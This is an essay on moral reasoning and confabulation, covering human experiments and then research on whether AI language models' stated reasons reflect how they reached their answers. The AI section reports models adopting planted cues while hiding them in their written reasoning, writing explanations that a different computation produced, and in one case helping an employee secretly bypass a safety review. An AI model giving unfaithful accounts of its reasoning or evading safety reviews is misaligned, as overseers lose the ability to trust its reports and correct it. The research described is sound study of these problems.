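McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, reply that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that one's judgment depends on it. They imagine that Pat doesn't want to go swimming because it's too much effort. His friend John adds that there is a surfing competition, so the beach will be crowded, and Pat says, "Yeah exactly!" The crowd would be a good reason to stay at home, but it isn't why Pat decided to. In their survey of 110 people, 22 said there was nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did, yet 12 of those 22 expected harm or agreed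 that breaking moral norms for fun is inherently wrong. These beliefs hadn't led them to condemn the act, so we shouldn't assume that the same beliefs explain why other people condemned it.

McHugh and colleagues therefore ruled out dumbfounding only if a person both agreed with a reason and had written it down when asked to explain the judgment. By that standard, 8 of the remaining 52 people were dumbfounded, whereas by Royzman's standard nobody was. The stricter test may count too many people as dumbfounded, because a reason can move someone who doesn't think to write it down. Even so, the nurse's colleague has reason to be cautious. If he suggests that she waited because the patient had stopped listening, and she agrees, she may only be doing what Pat did.

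Later studies suggest that dumbfounding is real but less common than Haidt's interviews implied. When McHugh, McGann and colleagues repeated the interviews in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), people admitted to having no reason in 17% of cases. In 2023, McHugh and colleagues gave four stories to 42 Chinese students and 181 Indian participants. About half of each group said at least once that something was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Dumbfounding wasn't confined to disgusting acts, since among the Indian participants it was most common, at 26%, for a story about pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people.

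Some people may be unable to give reasons because they never heard any. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* argues that people rarely discuss taboo acts, and mostly just call them wrong and change the subject. In 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. This would fit Annas's account of learning, since people who learned a judgment without reasons would have none to give. Others may have reasons but be unable to give them at that moment. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* studied 1,686 people and found that they gave fewer reasons when they had something else to keep in mind, as a nurse on a busy ward usually does.

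### Principles that people follow but can't state

The dumbfounding studies leave it unclear what people's judgments depended on. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006), Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser could be more precise because they wrote pairs of stories that differed in one important respect. They asked anyone who judged the two stories differently to justify the difference. The nurse's colleague asks the same question about the man and the woman two beds along.

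They tested three principles. Under the action principle, harming someone by doing something is worse than causing the same harm by doing nothing. Under the contact principle, harm is worse if it involves touching the victim. Under the intention principle, harming someone as a means to an end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. For example, suppose you can save five people by diverting a train onto a side track. In one story, a heavy object on the side track will stop the train, but a man standing in front of the object will die. In the other, only the man's body will stop the train. Many people think diverting the train is worse in the second story.

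People's judgments followed all three principles, but their ability to justify those judgments varied. About 80% gave an adequate justification when the stories differed in action, about 60% when they differed in contact, and only about a third when they differed in intention. In *Our multi-system moral psychology*, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) describe findings like these as a central motivation for the view that moral judgments are intuitive.

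In these results, whether people could explain their moral judgments depended on the principle. Even those who stated a principle may not have been aware of it when they judged. With two stories side by side, a person might work out the difference between them and then assume that it had influenced her judgment.

Even so, stating a principle can be valuable. Some people who recognised that physical contact had affected their judgments were reluctant to accept that it mattered morally. They could then ask whether to judge the two cases alike. The people who couldn't identify the intention principle had no such opportunity to question it, although philosophers have argued about it for centuries and many reject it.

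### Arguing for the opposite opinion

Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg found in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012) that people will even explain moral opinions they don't hold. They asked 160 volunteers to rate their agreement with moral statements, such as that the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic. When a volunteer turned the page of the survey, glue on the back of the clipboard removed some of the statements and exposed others that said the opposite. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had strongly opposed surveillance now seemed to have strongly supported it. The researchers then asked the volunteers to read out some of their answers and explain them.

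The volunteers missed most of the changes, and 69% accepted at least one of the two reversed statements. About half argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. These arguments can't have been the reasons for their original answers, though they may have sounded no worse than arguments for those answers would have.

Some of these volunteers may have had no firm view. Someone who supports surveillance of terrorists but opposes surveillance of everyone else could argue honestly for either side. But in that case, a confident explanation is also poor evidence of a settled view, and practical wisdom is supposed to be a settled capacity.

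People can describe their choices more accurately with help. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, used a similar trick with photographs of faces, secretly swapping the one a person had chosen for another. People in earlier research had missed the swap about 80% of the time, but when a trained interviewer guided them through a description of how they had chosen, they noticed it in 80% of cases. The study didn't test moral choices, but it suggests that people sometimes misreport their choices because they haven't examined them carefully, rather than because they can't. The nurse's colleague would probably learn more by asking the nurse what she saw when she came into the room than by asking her to justify herself.

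An interviewer probably couldn't help people find the cause of their judgment if it had nothing to do with the case. In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust when they read a certain ordinary word. When the word appeared in a story about wrongdoing, they condemned the wrongdoer more harshly. In one story, a student called Dan merely chose discussion topics that would interest both professors and students. Some people who read a version containing the word thought Dan had done something wrong, and one explained that he seemed to be "up to something". Such effects may be unusual, since a later review by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin found that unrelated disgust makes moral judgments only slightly harsher on average, and perhaps not at all after allowing for unpublished studies. But the readers who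 condemned Dan could not have discovered the cause by reflecting honestly on the story.

### Professional philosophers

Unlike most of the people in these experiments, philosophers have special training in explaining moral judgments. They can often state principles and defend them to critics, the two highest levels of articulacy. If articulacy protected people from irrelevant influences, philosophers should be the best protected.

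In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics several pairs of moral cases. In one pair, a person saves five people from a runaway trolley either by diverting it towards one person or by pushing someone into its path. People who read about the pushing first tended to judge the two cases more alike. The order of the cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's.

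Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked whether the participants accepted general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. The order in which philosophers had read the cases substantially influenced which principles they endorsed. A philosopher who accepted the doctrine could probably have given an excellent argument for it, but she would be unlikely to mention that she might have rejected it if the cases had come in a different order.

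Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015) that the effect of order was no smaller among philosophers who said they had already had a stable opinion on the issue, or that they were experts on it. They also made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case before answering, but this didn't reduce the effect.

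These studies are a problem for Annas's 1995 requirement that experts be able to justify their judgments from general principles. If philosophers first judge the cases and then adopt whichever principle fits, the principle can't correct a judgment that the order of the cases has distorted. Annas could fairly reply that philosophers are not especially virtuous and that trolley cases are far from everyday life. But if being able to state principles makes people's moral judgments more reliable, we would expect philosophers to have done better.

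The studies don't show that people who rely on intuition judge better either, because the order in which the cases were presented changed the judgments themselves. Non-philosophers were just as susceptible to this effect, so being less articulate didn't protect them.

### Intuitions with reasons behind them

Haidt's opponents can agree that most moral judgments are quick and that people put their reasons into words later. De Caro and colleagues describe a common reply, defended by the philosopher Hanno Sauer among others, that automatic judgments can be rational if earlier reasoning has shaped them. Suppose a man used to laugh at jokes about a colleague's stammer. One day he thought about how the laughter must feel to her, and he made himself stop. Years later he winces at such a joke before he has had time to think. If he explains that the joke humiliates her, he puts that reason into words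 after he winces, but it is also why he winces.

Annas's account of learning would lead us to expect this sort of history. It also means that a reason someone reconstructs afterwards can be the one that moved them. However, a man who winces only because his new friends disapprove of such jokes could give the same explanation. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know how each person learned to wince, or see how each behaves among people who find the jokes funny.

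Intuitions can also improve without explicit reasoning. In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale*, Peter Railton (2014) argues that experience can attune the emotions behind them to risks and benefits that people haven't put into words. He compares Julie and Mark to a brother and sister who play Russian roulette for fun. Even if neither was hurt, we would rightly be appalled that they took such a terrible risk. On this view, the dumbfounded students may have sensed a real danger, even if they couldn't defend their judgment to the interviewer.

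De Caro and colleagues also object to the assumption that emotions are blind until reasoning corrects them. They imagine a woodcutter who has learned to feel afraid when he hears a snake rustling in the grass. When he moves to Sardinia, where there are no vipers, he is still afraid at first. The fear fades as he gets used to knowing that the noise is harmless, so it responds to what he knows even though it is automatic.

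Railton's account doesn't show that intuitions generally have good reasons behind them. The woodcutter finds out that nothing bites him, but the girl whose town taught her to be disgusted by interracial marriage may never meet anyone who corrects her. The account helps to explain how a person who can't put her reasons into words could judge well, but someone still has to check whether her experience taught her the right thing.

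Conscious reasoning also sometimes affects moral judgments directly. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on research in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms, though not to consequences. If people reasoned only to defend judgments they had already made, reasoning shouldn't have changed what they chose.

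### Reasons that become true later

An explanation can be wrong about why a person acted and still affect what they do next. In defending this view, *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) accepts that people who rationalise an action invent beliefs and desires that would have made it reasonable. But Cushman argues that instincts, habits and social norms often lead people to do sensible things for reasons they don't know. By asking what would make their behaviour reasonable, people can learn something useful for deliberating about other things.

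Suppose the nurse left the man's room because she was tired and dreaded the conversation, and she later tells her colleague that she waited because the man had stopped listening. Her explanation is false, but it gives her a good rule. If she takes it seriously, she will look for signs of panic in her next patient, and will tell a calm one straight away even though she is tired. By the end of the month, she may be acting on the reason she made up.

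There is some evidence that giving reasons can change what people think, but it isn't entirely reassuring, because the change occurred even when researchers had chosen the conclusion. In *False beliefs and confabulation can lead to lasting changes in political attitudes*, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed some of participants' answers to political questions. They asked one group only to confirm the answers and another group to argue for them as well. A week later, both groups' opinions had shifted towards the reversed answers, but the shift was considerably larger among people who had argued for them.

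Cushman's argument therefore depends on people having acted sensibly in the first place. If the nurse tells herself that she waited because men in their seventies can't cope with bad news, she will treat the next such patient worse. She needs someone to challenge that explanation before acting on it becomes a habit. Her colleague can do this without knowing whether it was her real reason, just by asking about a man of seventy-five who wants to hear everything at once.

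### What a good explanation is worth

The ward manager wanted the nurse's explanation as evidence that she could break bad news unsupervised. But a perceptive nurse, an exhausted nurse who is confabulating and a nurse who has read a good textbook might all say that the patient had stopped listening. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of what moved the nurse. It is better evidence of what she thinks would be a good reason, so a bad explanation can be very informative. If she says that patients are happier not knowing, the manager shouldn't leave her alone with them, whatever her real motive was.

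This problem is much less serious for a developmental requirement, because a teacher's reasons can help a learner even if they aren't the ones that moved the teacher. The senior nurse who told her trainees to wait until a patient could take the news in may have been wrong about why she used to wait. The trainees still learned to look at the patient, and a trainee's question about a hard case might have made her reconsider her own practice.

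Annas and Hills think that being able to explain one's reasons is part of virtue, but both versions of this requirement have a problem. If a virtuous person only has to be able to give good reasons, the exhausted nurse meets the requirement, although she acted out of dread. If the reasons also have to be the ones that moved her, the requirement is much more plausible, but neither she nor her listeners can easily tell whether she meets it. Annas and Hills can reasonably choose the second version, since a requirement can be correct even if it is hard to check, but they can't then treat a nurse's eloquence as proof that she meets it.

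The evidence that people often judge first and find reasons later supports the Dreyfus brothers and Stichter. The evidence from the bystander experiments, in which people failed to help and didn't know why, helps their case less. A nurse who trusts her sense of the moment and never explains it could easily be slower to tell patients bad news when more of her colleagues are on duty. Someone would have to compare the times she spoke to her patients with the staff rota to discover this, because she couldn't detect it by examining her feelings or report it if her colleagues asked.

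## Do AI systems' stated moral reasons show how they reached their answers?

Researchers can ask an AI system the same moral question thousands of times, change one detail, and check whether its stated reasons mention that detail when it changes the answer. They can't test the nurse this way, because they can't return her to the same bedside again and again with a different number of colleagues on duty to find out what makes her wait. With some AI systems, researchers can also examine the computation that produced the answer.

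### Where a model's reasons come from

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that generates text by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. It learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including court judgments, advice columns and people's explanations of their own decisions. Developers then train it further, partly by rewarding answers that human or AI raters prefer. If someone asks such a model whether to report a friend who has cheated, it can produce both an answer and good reasons, because its training text contains many examples of both. Nothing in this process guarantees that the stated reasons match what produced the answer.

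The Dreyfus brothers had an older kind of AI in mind when they wrote about inarticulate experts. Programmers used to interview doctors and other specialists, write down their rules, and build "expert systems" that applied them. The brothers argued that such systems would never match the specialists, because experts don't work by the rules they state when asked. This argument doesn't apply directly to today's models, which learn from examples, as the brothers' experts do. But those experts struggle to explain themselves, whereas a language model can nearly always produce an explanation, because it learned from people's explanations as well as their decisions.

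Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning can influence the answer, because everything a model has written so far affects what it writes next. If someone asks for an explanation afterwards, the model writes it with the answer already there, so the explanation can't have produced the answer. It may still be accurate, just as a man who winces at a joke about his colleague's stammer may correctly explain later why he winced.

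Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also be unfaithful. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), reasoning is faithful only if the question influences the answer through the written steps. If the model would give the same answer whatever the steps contained, the steps don't show how it reached that answer. Similarly, a judge might decide on a verdict when she sees the defendant's face, then write ten pages about evidence that played no part in her decision before announcing it.

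### Planting a cue

The first well-known tests of faithfulness resembled Maier's experiment with the swinging cord. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added a cue, such as a suggested answer, to a question and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues used the same kind of test on models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. In both studies, models frequently adopted the suggested answer and argued for it without mentioning the suggestion. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which reviews this work, adds that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. This is more reassuring about difficult calculations than about moral questions, which a model can often answer without written reasoning.

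Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Their cues concerned what the user already believed. In the ethical scenarios, for example, the user preferred either to judge acts by their results or to follow moral rules. Some cues summarised the user's view, while others were raw material, such as emails or a browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool had fetched.

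The researchers then checked how often the written reasoning mentioned a decision to suit the user, counting only answers that matched the user's preference. On all 15 models, it did so less often when the model had to infer the preference than when the preference was stated, and less often when the cue came from a fetched document than from a message. The gap between messages and documents ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. The written reasoning was therefore a fuller account of the same influence in some conversations than in others.

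The user's preference may not have influenced some of the answers whose reasoning didn't admit to that influence. Between 43% and 58% of answers matched the preference, but each scenario appeared with both preferences, so some answers would have matched the user's preference without the model being told it. Also, an AI system judged what the reasoning said. A second AI judge found more admissions for every model, although it confirmed the overall pattern.

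### Predicting the next answer

Tests with planted cues are becoming less useful because the cues change the newest models' answers less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a different test, similar to the colleague's question about the woman two beds along. If an explanation gives the real basis of a decision, it should help someone predict what the same decision-maker will do in a similar case.

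In one study, 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, made decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. Other AI models then predicted what each would decide when a few details of the case changed. Seeing the explanation eliminated 11% to 37% of the errors they would otherwise have made, depending on which model wrote it.

A model's own explanations also helped the predictors more than explanations of the same answer by models from other families (Claude 4.5 is one family and Gemini 3 another). This is some evidence that models have information about their own decisions that outsiders lack, unlike Nisbett and Wilson's participants, whose explanations outsiders could reproduce. But the advantage was only about two to four percentage points, and the predictors could have learned most of what they learned from a model's explanation by reading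 another model's guess at its reasons.

Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where they eliminated only 6% of errors, compared with 43% for predictions about diabetes. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Many philosophers would defend the principle, but it can't be the whole basis of a choice that changes with the sex of the victims.

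Each model answered each question only once, so any single reversal could be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues checked for this by questioning two other models repeatedly, and concluded that random variation accounted for less than half of the failures.

### Models that talk like Kohlberg's best students

GPT-5.2 stated a principle and then acted against it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models for such mismatches and also measured how elevated their reasons sounded. The researchers used six dilemmas, including Heinz and the drug, an overcrowded lifeboat, and a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth. They either asked for a response without further instructions, told the model to reason step by step, or told it to answer as a moral philosopher. AI judges then assigned each of more than 600 responses to one of Kohlberg's six stages of moral development.

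The judges placed 86% of the responses in the two highest stages, which are based on universal principles, and 10% in the fourth, which is based on rules and social order. Kasat and colleagues put about half of human answers in the fourth stage and about a fifth in the top two. The models' scores varied little with model size, instructions or dilemma. Average scores for the dilemmas ranged from 5.28 for a case about stolen food to 5.61 for a runaway trolley.

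Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They suggest that training has taught the models to sound like mature moral reasoners without the development that usually underlies such language. Raters who reward ethical-sounding answers may well favour those that mention dignity and universal rights. One model specialised for programming used a sparser moral vocabulary, which fits this explanation.

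Lofty language does not by itself show that an AI system's stated reason differs from how it reached its answer. A student who learned to talk about human dignity from a book may still refuse to humiliate someone out of respect for that person's dignity. Arguing from principle about both a lifeboat dilemma and a stolen loaf of bread is not suspicious in itself either, since a consistent philosopher would do the same.

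The comparison between reasons and choices bears more directly on faithfulness. In most models, the reasons broadly matched the choices. In some, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, the justification appealed to universal principles while the choice seemed to belong to the third or fourth stage. This mismatch is harder to interpret than GPT-5.2's shift. Kohlberg thought that people at the same stage could disagree about whether Heinz should steal the drug, so it is unclear what it means for a choice to belong to a stage, or how badly a "stage four" choice conflicts with a "stage six" reason.

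Three AI judges largely agreed in their scores, but their training was similar to that of the models they were judging, so all three may overrate the same vocabulary. Kasat and colleagues recommend checking the scores against human judges. They also accept that they can't tell from the responses alone what went on inside the models.

### The same verdict on different grounds

Models and people may reach the same verdict but disagree about why it is right. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral cases to human annotators and seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the annotators' majority verdict in 88% to 89% of cases. For 300 of the cases, the annotators and models also chose the grounds for their verdicts from a list.

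In one case, someone asks a driver whether he is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and he replies that he isn't, because he stole the car. The annotators and models all rejected this excuse. Two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant, presumably because a car thief owes the toll like anyone else, while all the models marked it as morally wrong. Across the cases about duties and excuses, the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time, while the annotators most often chose "irrelevant". The models also cited promise-keeping much less often than the annotators did.

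Such differences could affect how a model judges the next case. Someone who rejects the driver's excuse only because stealing is wrong would have no reason to reject an equally irrelevant excuse that involves no crime. In another case, a dog owner says he doesn't need to walk the dog soon because he walked it yesterday. All the annotators rejected this excuse as irrelevant, but one of the smaller models accepted it.

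However, the contrast between people and models is less sharp than it looks, because the annotators often disagreed with one another about which principles were at stake. In the cases about duties, their choices overlapped with each other's only slightly more than with the models' (0.265 against 0.235, where 1 would mean identical choices). There were also only five annotators, with broadly similar Central European backgrounds. Machidon and colleagues stress that the reason a model selects from a list need not have caused its verdict.

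Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found a similar pattern in judgments about motives. They compared five models with 867 people who had read about a physician whose colleague was billing an insurer for treatment he never gave. The physician either kept quiet or reported him to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Most of the models ranked the physician's character in roughly the same order as people did. But all five models rated a physician who reported the fraud as more eager to help others than one who kept quiet, while people rated him as no more eager. People also attributed more hostility to the whistleblower than the models did.

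The models may be the fairer judges here, since people can be too suspicious of whistleblowers. The study shows only that models and people can reach similar verdicts while giving different explanations of why someone acted. A hospital manager who asked a model about a whistleblower might get the same verdict a colleague would give, but not hear about the grudge the colleague would have mentioned.

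### Changing the wording

If a verdict rests on the facts of a case, it should stay the same when those facts are retold. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,939 posts from an internet forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The models judged each post in several versions. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts, about the same share as when the models judged an identical text again. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24%.

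In one post, a man whose girlfriend gets anxious from caffeine asks whether he was wrong to question her choice to drink tea. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three models blamed him, and Claude described him as "paternalistic" in its explanation. That may be true, but his behavior toward her was the same in both versions. His confidence may justify a harsher verdict, and a human reader might react the same way, but then an accurate explanation would have mentioned that confidence.

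Asking models to explain their reasons before giving a verdict changed about 23% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt changed almost as many, so the first result may reflect the change of format rather than an effect of writing out reasons first. Changes of format also altered 19% of verdicts from models that write long reasoning before they answer.

The models in this study are no longer the best available, and better ones may be more consistent. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that inducing an emotion reversed up to 20% of moral verdicts, with positive emotions making acts seem more acceptable, but that more capable models were less susceptible. These results show that a model can explain a verdict entirely from the facts of the case even when the phrasing helped to decide it. They don't establish that models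 judge worse than people, whose judgments are fragile in similar ways. The philosophers, for example, judged two trolley cases differently depending on their order.

### Looking inside the model

A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in it, such as the pattern that precedes a particular answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On easy factual questions, they could detect the model's final answer long before a reader could have inferred it from the written reasoning, which continued as if the question were still open. On difficult science questions, the reasoning looked much more like a genuine attempt to work out the answer. When the model wrote that it was reconsidering, its internal state had usually shifted too. These results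 do not settle how models treat moral questions, some of which may be as easy for them as recalling a fact.

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts a study in which Anthropic traced the computation inside its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model sometimes wrote a plausible chain of reasoning to support a given answer, although a different computation had produced it. This is the machine counterpart of confabulation, and no one could have detected it from the text.

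The moral words that models use can still correspond to something inside them. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) found distinct internal patterns for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in 14 models. When they strengthened or weakened a pattern, the models' moral responses shifted in predictable ways. A model's internal pattern for fairness can therefore influence its answers, but this doesn't show that it influenced any particular answer in which the model cites fairness.

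Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, came closer to testing a particular moral statement. They returned to the whistleblowing physician and used Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small model from Google. They trained probes on short texts that stated outright why someone had acted. They took a probe's reading just before the model rated one of the physician's motives, and compared it with the rating. They put both on a scale where 1 was the level for texts that stated the motive and 0 was the level for texts that stated its opposite.

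For self-interest and the wish to harm, the probe readings of the model's internal state and the model's own ratings were both low and did not differ reliably. For the admirable motives, the ratings were much higher than the readings. When the physician reported the fraud within the clinic, the probe readings were 0.69 for duty and 0.05 for concern for others, while the model's ratings of his motives were 1.18 and 0.79.

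Wu and Shi also checked that their probes could detect a bad motive. When they added a sentence giving the physician a reason to resent his colleague, the probe reading and the rating for hostility both rose. In a separate test, the model generated open-ended explanations of why an employee had reported his colleagues. Its answers almost never mentioned a wish to harm them, though between 8% and 16% of people's answers did. When the story included a grudge, more than half of the model's answers mentioned such a wish.

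A low reading shows only that the probe found little of the pattern it was meant to detect, and the model may represent concern for others in some other way. Four recent Claude models gave similarly generous ratings, but Wu and Shi couldn't examine their internal states. The model was also describing another person's motives. A model that overstates a stranger's sense of duty might also overstate duty's role in its own verdict, but that would need a separate test.

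Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words also warrant caution. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tried three and found that none helped an AI investigator predict how a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Changing the prompt and watching what happened was more informative. In one case, a model had helped an employee secretly get round a safety review, and the experiments traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

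Karvonen and colleagues then trained models on thousands of such experiments. The models became much better at predicting whether a given change would alter their own behaviour, even in kinds of cases that the training had not covered. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results. For now, a model trained this way may answer more reliably when asked whether it would have advised waiting if the patient had been calm than when asked why it advised waiting.

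## When should reasons be demanded, and what do they prove?

Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century English chief justice, reportedly advised an army officer who was about to govern a Caribbean island and would have to sit as a judge there, although he knew no law. Mansfield told him to decide as he thought justice required but never to give his reasons, because his decisions would probably be right and his reasons would certainly be wrong. English lawyers already had a maxim, recorded in 1661, that judges are not bound to explain their decisions.

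Like the Dreyfus brothers, Mansfield thought that a person could judge better than he could explain. His advice to give no reasons also protected the governor. Suppose two planters claim the same field, and the governor awards it to the man who has farmed it for twenty years without complaint from his neighbour. If the governor cites a statute that doesn't apply, the neighbour has grounds to appeal a fair decision. If he gives no reason, she has much less to attack, but she also can't tell whether he had a good reason, misread the deed or took a bribe.

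The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in a 1995 article that a reason commits the person who gives it, because a reason is usually more general than the decision it supports. If the governor says that twenty years of farming settles the matter, he implies that it would do so for other farmers too. In the next dispute he must decide the same way or explain what is different. A judge who has seen only one such dispute may sensibly not want to commit himself yet, and juries normally give no reasons.

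This commitment holds even if the stated reason wasn't the real one. If the governor took a bribe and used the twenty years as an excuse, a poor farmer can still quote his words back to him the following spring. To get out of the commitment, the governor has to find a difference between the two farms that other people will accept. So people can have good grounds for demanding explanations even from officials they don't believe.

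Mansfield was right that bad reasons can do damage. If other courts treat the governor's reasons as law, one mistaken reason can lead to wrong decisions in hundreds of cases, while a mistaken decision may affect only two planters. But withholding reasons is safe only if someone else can correct his decisions. A governor who judges badly and never explains himself may look just like one who judges well until somebody compares a large number of his cases.

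### When does having to explain oneself improve a judgment?

A judge who knows she will have to give reasons may also decide differently. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on how people judge when they expect to answer to someone. They concluded that people think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to someone whose views they don't know. It also helps if that person is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, cares about accuracy, and is interested in how they reach the judgment rather than in a particular outcome.

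When people know what their audience thinks, they tend to move towards that opinion, which saves them the trouble of working out their own. People who have already committed themselves to a view tend to look for arguments that support it. In an earlier experiment by Tetlock, people read the evidence in a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. They gave too much weight to whatever they read first, unless they knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict. Telling them only after they had read the evidence didn't prevent this mistake.

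Even warning people in advance that they will have to justify themselves can backfire. Lerner and Tetlock report that people in this position sometimes pay more attention to irrelevant details, perhaps to avoid being accused of ignoring something. They may also choose whatever is easiest to defend. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement, with staff from several advertising agencies. Those who had to answer to others sometimes emphasised what those people would find acceptable over the most accurate information. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), which considers how to improve the work of intelligence agencies, therefore warns that accountability is no cure-all and recommends careful trials of any new scheme.

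The angry son's telephone call is a poor way to improve the nurse's judgment, because it comes after she has acted and she knows exactly what he thinks. He deserves an answer, but she will probably defend herself. She might learn more from a monthly meeting at which a senior nurse from another hospital picks one of her patients and asks how she decided what to tell that patient. She would know that the meeting was coming, but not which patient the visitor would choose or what the visitor would have done.

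The meeting could still do harm if it made her second-guess herself at the bedside, since skilled people who abandon their first plan often end up with a worse one. It would probably help most with decisions she has a day or two to think about, such as whether to bring up stopping treatment.

Stichter accepts that people need stated reasons for laws and policies, even if an expert can do without them. Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that anyone who demands reasons should also consider when to ask and who should ask.

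### Why demand justifications from AI systems?

Suppose an AI system that screens job applications for a company rejects a woman who spent three years looking after her father. The system's justification includes a gap in her employment. She can check this, and may find that the system misread a date. She can also argue that employers shouldn't hold such a gap against anyone. If the company agrees, it can set the system to ignore time spent caring for relatives. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, says in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions by obscure algorithms, and that companies using such systems then escape proper scrutiny.

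The woman can object to the company's stated rule about employment gaps even if something else caused the rejection. But the company needs to know the cause to correct the system. If the system marked her down for her age, telling it to ignore the gap won't get her an interview. Models' explanations sometimes omit what influenced their decisions, so the company should fill the gap with an invented job and submit the application again. If the system still rejects her, the gap wasn't the whole explanation. The justification was still useful because it gave the company something to test first.

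Developers also risk training models to justify themselves in the wrong way. If raters reward explanations they find agreeable, a model may learn to emphasise whatever its audience will accept, as the advertising staff did.

### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London thinks people who demand explanations from medical AI overestimate how well doctors can explain their own treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Some treatments with excellent explanations did harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much of the breast as possible because they had a theory that this would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false.

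London therefore wants hospitals to judge a diagnostic system by its accuracy in careful tests, and to use it only for the tasks on which it passed. He appeals to Aristotle's remark that experienced people who lack a theory may succeed more often than people who have only a theory. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because doctors can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed.

London discusses an example that seems to count against him. Rich Caruana and his colleagues studied programs that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and found that an accurate one rated people with asthma as being at lower risk than average. Their risk was lower only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the program to decide whom to send home might have killed them. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate program that they could read and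 adjust.

London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs that care. He is right, but a hospital is more likely to notice the mistake if someone can see that asthma lowers a patient's score.

His argument is hard to extend from diagnosis to moral advice. Researchers can count the tumours a system missed, but, as Musschenga pointed out about moral intuitions, they have no such check when people disagree about the right answer. People who disagree will want to hear the adviser's reasons. We can still judge an adviser by its conduct, but we need to argue about what counts as good conduct.

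### Is AI held to a double standard?

London also points out that doctors constantly make judgments that nobody else can inspect. A doctor might guess that a drug will suit a patient less well because of his age and other illnesses, without being able to say exactly how she weighed them. She can rationalise the decision afterwards, but several stories might fit it equally well. An AI system can supply such a story too, and neither the doctor nor the system can let us follow every step that led to the decision. Critics therefore complain that people hold AI to a double standard.

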